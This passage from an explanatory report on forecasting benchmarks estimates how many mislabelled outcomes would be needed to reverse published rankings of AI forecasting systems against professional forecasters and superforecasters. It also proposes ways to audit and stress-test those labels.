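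Liptay and colleagues also came close to a forecast-guided audit. They had expert forecasters examine the 130 questions on which the Opus 4.6 agent had done worst, either outright or compared with FutureSearch's own forecaster. Wrong labels should be concentrated in a group like this. But the experts were looking for bad reasoning, which they found on 24 questions, and the paper doesn't mention checking the outcomes. The experts saw no significant error of judgement on the other 106. Bad luck or missing information probably explains most of those poor forecasts, but these questions would be a good place to start looking for swapped labels, and checking them would take about 23 hours.

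Outsiders could audit the recorded outcomes without FutureSearch's help. Each row of the BTF-2 file contains the criteria, the label, a cited explanation of the outcome and a strong forecast, so a few lines of code can sort the questions by how far the label was from the forecast. Readers can also use the explanations to find questions that were labeled "No" because no news of the event was found.

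The successor, BTF-3, has 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 numeric ones. FutureSearch's results page describes several checks for leaked answers. In one, FutureSearch looked for questions on which Claude Opus 5 was nearly certain and correct while every other model disagreed, and found none. The page describes no audit of the labels. FutureSearch could use the forecasts it already has to find suspect labels, by looking for questions on which every model was nearly certain and apparently wrong.

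## Effects on rankings and on comparisons with humans

Wrong labels can reverse a ranking if the total lead, which is the average lead per question multiplied by the number of questions, is small enough. When the total lead is large, the ranking can stay the same even if a few per cent of the labels are wrong. In 2026, two widely cited results on whether AI has caught up with expert human forecasters had total leads so small that a single wrong label could have changed who came first.

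### Bots against professionals in spring 2026

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, September 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots in the FutureEval tournament. Metaculus chose the bots by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Over the 99 shared questions, the bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

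Suppose that on one question the professionals gave Yes a probability of 0.98, the bots gave it 0.90, and the event happened. With the correct label, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(0.90/0.98), a loss of about 8.5 points. If the resolver had recorded No, the score would be 100 × ln(0.10/0.02), a gain of about 161. The wrong label would raise the bots' total by 169 points and their average by 1.7, from −1.25 to +0.46, and Metaculus would have announced that the bots were ahead.

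Reversing a label moves this score by 100 times the difference between the two teams' log odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). The professionals' total lead was about 124 points. One reversed label can therefore erase it if the professionals were the more confident team, the error went against them, and the teams' odds differed by a factor of at least 3.4, for example with forecasts of 0.98 and 0.93 or of 0.90 and 0.72. If the published results already contain the error in the example, correcting it would widen the professionals' lead to about 3 points.

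The original lead was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.247). After the hypothetical swap, the interval would run from roughly −4.4 to 5.3, still including zero. The swap would not change Metaculus's main conclusion that the sample is too small to say which team is better.

Metaculus also reports that the professionals had the better score on 64 per cent of the questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A few wrong labels against a confident team would produce that pattern, but ordinary luck would too, because the more confident team tends to often win by small margins and occasionally lose by a lot. The published interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so at most one result could be as extreme as +161. Metaculus could check the few questions with the largest margins in each direction in an hour or two.

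Individual rankings are even more fragile. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot on the shared questions, but the ninth's total score was only 90 points higher than the best bot's. Reversing the resolution of one question could have closed that gap if their odds on it differed by a factor of 2.5. Among the bots, which competed for $50,000 in prizes, the winner had 5,442 points and the runner-up had 5,293. Metaculus says that none of the top ten bots clearly stands apart from the others.

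The result from the second quarter of 2025 is much less vulnerable to label errors. The bots trailed the professionals by 20.03 points over 93 questions, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. It would take 11 errors as large as the one in the example, about one question in eight, to create that gap, all favouring the professionals. Label errors are therefore very unlikely to explain why the bots did so much better a year later, although the two seasons used different questions.

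The next season was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. They took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in spring. Neither season settles who is ahead, but together they are better evidence of near-equality than either is alone, because they used separate questions and a wrong label in one cannot affect the other.

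### The parity dispute on ForecastBench

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best system, from Cassi AI, uses several language models to research and forecast each question. A test of the hypothesis that Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The Institute also reported that Cassi was the first AI system known to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which it considers the better test of human-like judgement.

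The superforecasting company Good Judgment replied a week later with *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, and it cites research in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions, and that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repeat market prices.

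Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market, while Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Nobody disputes what the Federal Reserve decided, so the test is practically free of label errors. But the Fed normally makes only eight of these decisions a year, and the test began with the November 2024 decision.

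The Institute had already acknowledged the age of the human forecasts and said that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The superforecasters and the current systems have answered no questions in common, so the comparison relies on an adjustment for difficulty. On market questions, the tournament leaderboard subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. For a forecast f, a market price m on the day forecasts were due and an outcome y, the adjusted score is

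(f − y)² − (m − y)².

A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Because y is either 0 or 1, reversing the label changes the score by twice the distance between the forecast and the market price, 2 × |f − m|. The table shows this for a market price of 0.70.

| Forecast | Adjusted score if Yes | Adjusted score if No | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
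| 0.70, copied from the market | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.20 |

A system that copies the exact price used for scoring scores zero whatever the label, so label errors don't affect it. But Dominus points out that the price in the question file is ten days older than the one used for scoring. If the price moved from 0.66 to 0.70 in that time, a system that copied the older price would still gain or lose 0.08 from a wrong label. A system that looked up the current price when it submitted its forecast would avoid this.

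The subtraction also protects independent forecasters from wrong labels on questions that the market considers nearly settled. By Dominus's count, about half of the market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If a forecaster gives 0.97, the market price is 0.95 and someone wrongly records No, the ordinary squared error rises by 0.94 but the adjusted score rises by only 0.04. Wrong labels still seriously distort the adjusted score when the forecaster disagreed strongly with the market.

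The superforecasters' record is short enough for resolution errors to matter. Dominus reanalysed the benchmark's data in a forum post of August 2026 and calculated that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, against 0.1003 for the market. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Summed over the 57 questions, their advantage over the market is about 0.99.

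Suppose the superforecasters had forecast 0.90 on one of these questions when the market was at 0.70, and the event happened. If ForecastBench had mistakenly recorded No, the error would have worsened their average by 0.40/57, or 0.007. That would move it from the published −0.0173 to −0.0103 and lower their score on the leaderboard's 100-point scale from 75.6 to about 74.2.

Conversely, if the published record already contains this error, correcting it would affect the July announcement by raising the superforecasters to about 77.1, above Cassi's 76.6. Cassi's adjusted score of −0.0220 is only 0.0047 better than the superforecasters'. One correction in their favour would erase that lead if they had differed from the market by 14 percentage points or more on the question. A smaller error could undermine the superforecasters' apparent win over the market. If they had been right to differ from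 the market by five points on a question, reversing its label would move the upper end of their interval to about zero.

These calculations don't show that any of the 57 labels is wrong, and ForecastBench would not count a dubious platform ruling as an error. But anyone who treats the ranking as evidence of forecasting skill should be as wary of dubious rulings as of wrong labels. One or two wrong labels would not undermine the claim that the best systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but they would undermine the claim that an AI system has moved ahead on market questions, which was already weak because the intervals overlap.

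The superforecasters' lead in April was harder to attribute to resolution errors. Good Judgment reported market scores of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system, or Brier scores of roughly 0.039 and 0.059. Creating that gap would have taken three errors as large as the one in the example.

The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench fell from 80.3 to 75.6 by August, which Dominus attributes to the way ForecastBench calculates its 100-point scale. Before converting a score to that scale, ForecastBench adds back the market's average squared error over all resolved market questions, and that average rose by 37 per cent in four months as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed the same. Because the 100-point score can change even when no labels have been corrected, a search for label changes should use the adjusted scores.

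Label errors are unlikely to undermine another of Dominus's findings. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better. Random errors pull scores towards the market's, so they would make the 442 entries look slightly better than they are.

The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On 19 November, after talking to people at the Institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans, but still linked to the July post. A new round would answer the complaint about old forecasts, though not the one about superforecasters working alone. A larger round would also reduce the effect of each label error.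 With 400 resolved market questions, the error in the example would move the average by 0.001 instead of 0.007.

### How many errors it would take

The next table applies the same reasoning to several published gaps. For the Metaculus results, each error is the one in the earlier example, with forecasts of 0.98 and 0.90. For the others, each error is on a question where the two forecasts were 0.2 apart, which moves the total by 0.40. All the errors have to favour the same side.

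| Comparison | Average gap | Questions | Errors needed | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus professionals over bots, spring 2026 | 1.25 points | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Metaculus professionals over bots, second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 points | 93 | 11 | 12% |
| Cassi over superforecasters, market questions | 0.0047 | 57 | 1 | 2% |
| Superforecasters over the market | 0.0173 | 57 | 3 | 5% |
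| GPT-5 over GPT-5 Mini, FutureSearch's questions | 0.006 | 1,494 | 23 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro over Gemini 2.5 Flash, same questions | 0.045 | 1,494 | 169 | 11% |

For Cassi, the 57 questions are the superforecasters', because an error there moves only the human score.

GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini looks as fragile as the first result when measured by the share of questions, but random errors are far less likely to reverse it. If 2 per cent of FutureSearch's labels are wrong, about 30 questions are affected and the errors partly cancel, whereas a single error among 99 or 57 questions has no others to offset it. To reverse the lead, at least 27 of the 30 errors would have to help the same model. If each error was equally likely to help either model, the chance of that would be less than one in 100,000.

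Errors that consistently favoured GPT-5 could explain its lead, because 23 is well within the range consistent with the hand check. There is no obvious reason for such a bias, though, since OpenAI makes both models and Google's Gemini did most of the labelling. Gemini 3 Pro would still lead Gemini 2.5 Flash even with a strong bias of this kind.

Bosse and colleagues also tested a forecasting method on 500 of the questions. They had GPT-5 research and forecast three to five smaller questions related to each one, then gave the results to Gemini 3 Pro, whose Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Twelve errors of the size used in the table could account for that gain, but Gemini 3 Pro made both sets of forecasts, so any mistakes it tends to share with the resolver should affect both scores similarly. The small sample is a bigger concern, because the new method did better in 94.4 per cent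 of random resamples, just short of the usual standard for significance.

### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

No forecasting benchmark discussed here has published its rankings before and after a full correction of its labels. Researchers in other fields have made that comparison, and the overall order usually changes little.

In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues searched for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. A program flagged suspicious items, and five paid workers judged each item the researchers sent for checking. Estimated error rates ranged from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to 10 per cent for a set of quick sketches, with an average of at least 3.3 per cent. The researchers then scored 34 image-recognition models on ImageNet with both the original and the corrected labels and found the ranking largely unchanged.

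On the mislabelled images alone, larger models did worse after the labels were corrected. NASNet fell from first of 34 models to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. These images made up only 2.9 per cent of the cleaned test set, too few to affect the overall ranking. To find out what share would change it, the researchers simulated removing correctly labelled images. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the mislabelled share reached about 9 per cent.

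That finding is reassuring only about the errors the program caught. Experts found faults in 16 per cent of a sample of images that the program had not flagged, so the true error rate on ImageNet may be closer to 20 per cent. Choosing the right category for an image that shows several objects is also different from recording whether an event happened. The result that applies best to forecasting benchmarks is that an overall ranking can be stable even when the wrong labels strongly favour some models.

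*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines image tests built from pictures that earlier models got wrong, a selection method that concentrates label errors. Correcting the labels in a sample of one such test, ImageNet-Hard, changed the relative order of about one in 20 pairs of models (Kendall's tau = 0.90). It also reversed a broader conclusion about how 22 models performed on the hard images. With the original labels, they scored 3.7 percentage points below what their ordinary accuracy would predict, but with the corrected labels they scored 2.1 points above it.

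Corrections can also help some kinds of system more than others. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested systems on choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, and scored the same saved answers to 4,861 items against three successively better sets of labels. Language models gained the most. Older systems trained specifically for the task gained less, because their remaining mistakes were mostly on items other than the corrected ones. Bots and human professionals probably also differ in which questions they get wrong, so a correction could help one group more than the other. Forecasting organisers could run the same test with their saved forecasts.

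Badly written questions can affect rankings too. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed the questions that an automated check had flagged as faulty. Removing those flagged for writing errors moved models by up to two places, more than removing questions at random did. The paper suggests that the effect may be larger among models of similar ability. Models at the top of most forecasting leaderboards are similar in ability.

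### Why a bootstrap interval leaves out label error

The intervals and p-values for ForecastBench and FutureSearch's questions come from the bootstrap method. For the superforecasters, a program draws 57 questions at random from their 57, allowing repeats, and calculates the average score, then does this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of these averages and estimates how much the result depends on the particular questions asked.

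Each question keeps its recorded label in every resample. If three of the 57 labels are wrong, a typical resample also contains about three wrong labels, and the interval forms around an average that includes those errors. Metaculus instead calculates its intervals with a standard formula, which also assumes the labels are correct.

The bootstrap partly accounts for a single error with a large effect. A little over a third of the resamples leave out any given question, and others include it two or three times, so such an error widens the interval. The bootstrap cannot detect a tendency for errors to favour one side, because that tendency is present in nearly every resample.

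Suppose two forecasters are equally good, but 1 per cent of labels are wrong and each wrong label gives the same forecaster an advantage of 0.40. That forecaster will appear to lead by an average of 0.004 per question, however many questions there are. Liptay and colleagues' comparison of two Gemini versions implies that the difference in score between similar models has a standard deviation of about 0.13 per question. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then extend about 0.026 on either side of the average at 100 questions, but only 0.0026 at 10,000. Beyond roughly 4,300 questions, the interval would exclude zero more often than not, and the benchmark's builder would report a difference in skill that did not exist.

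The same limit applies to other measures of stability. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1 per cent of Bosse and colleagues' resamples. According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute found that after 50 days about 70 per cent of the top quarter in ForecastBench's market rankings stay in the top quarter. Both rankings could be just as stable if the same mistakes had affected them from the start.

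### A simple sensitivity test

One direct way to test conclusions is to assume that some of the labels are wrong and check which conclusions still hold. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a study of trends in benchmark design, did this with its own classifications of research papers. Four of the larger trends kept their direction even if up to 5 per cent of the labels in each year were wrong, but the direction of several smaller ones was uncertain. The study therefore emphasises the larger changes and describes the smaller ones cautiously.

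For two forecasters, the test requires only their forecasts and the recorded outcomes. On each question where the leader was closer to the recorded outcome, reversing the label would reduce its lead by twice the difference between the two forecasts. These reductions are added from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds the total lead. The number of reductions added is the smallest number of errors that could have put the wrong forecaster first.

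Suppose one system leads another by an average of 0.010 over 200 questions, a total of 2.0, and the largest reductions in that total from changing a single label are 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two add up to 2.1, so two wrong labels could reverse the order. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the set should contain about four wrong labels, so the lead fails the test. Someone should then check those two questions by hand. If both labels are right, the next four reductions add up to 2.2, so a reversal would take at least four errors among the unchecked labels. Checking can continue until a reversal would take more errors than could plausibly remain.

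This test is demanding because it assumes that the errors fell where they would do the most damage. Suppose 3 per cent of FutureSearch's labels, or about 45, were wrong, all on questions where two models' forecasts were 0.5 apart. The gap between the models would move by 0.030, enough to overturn Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 0.015 over GPT-5 but not its lead of 0.045 over Gemini 2.5 Flash. No pattern of errors up to the assumed number could overturn a lead that passes the test, but a lead that fails may still be genuine.

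A second run can show how random errors would affect the ranking. A program reverses a random 2 per cent of the labels, recalculates the ranking and repeats this 10,000 times. The result is slightly pessimistic, because the program adds new errors to those already in the data. If resolvers are more likely to miss events than to record events that did not happen, the program should mostly change Yes labels to No. To test the effect of missed annulments, it can delete questions instead, including those that helped the leader most.

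ForecastBench publishes its forecasts and outcomes, so anyone could run these tests on the superforecasters' market questions. FutureSearch's expert needed 13 minutes per question, and at that rate checking all 57 labels by hand would take about 12 hours.
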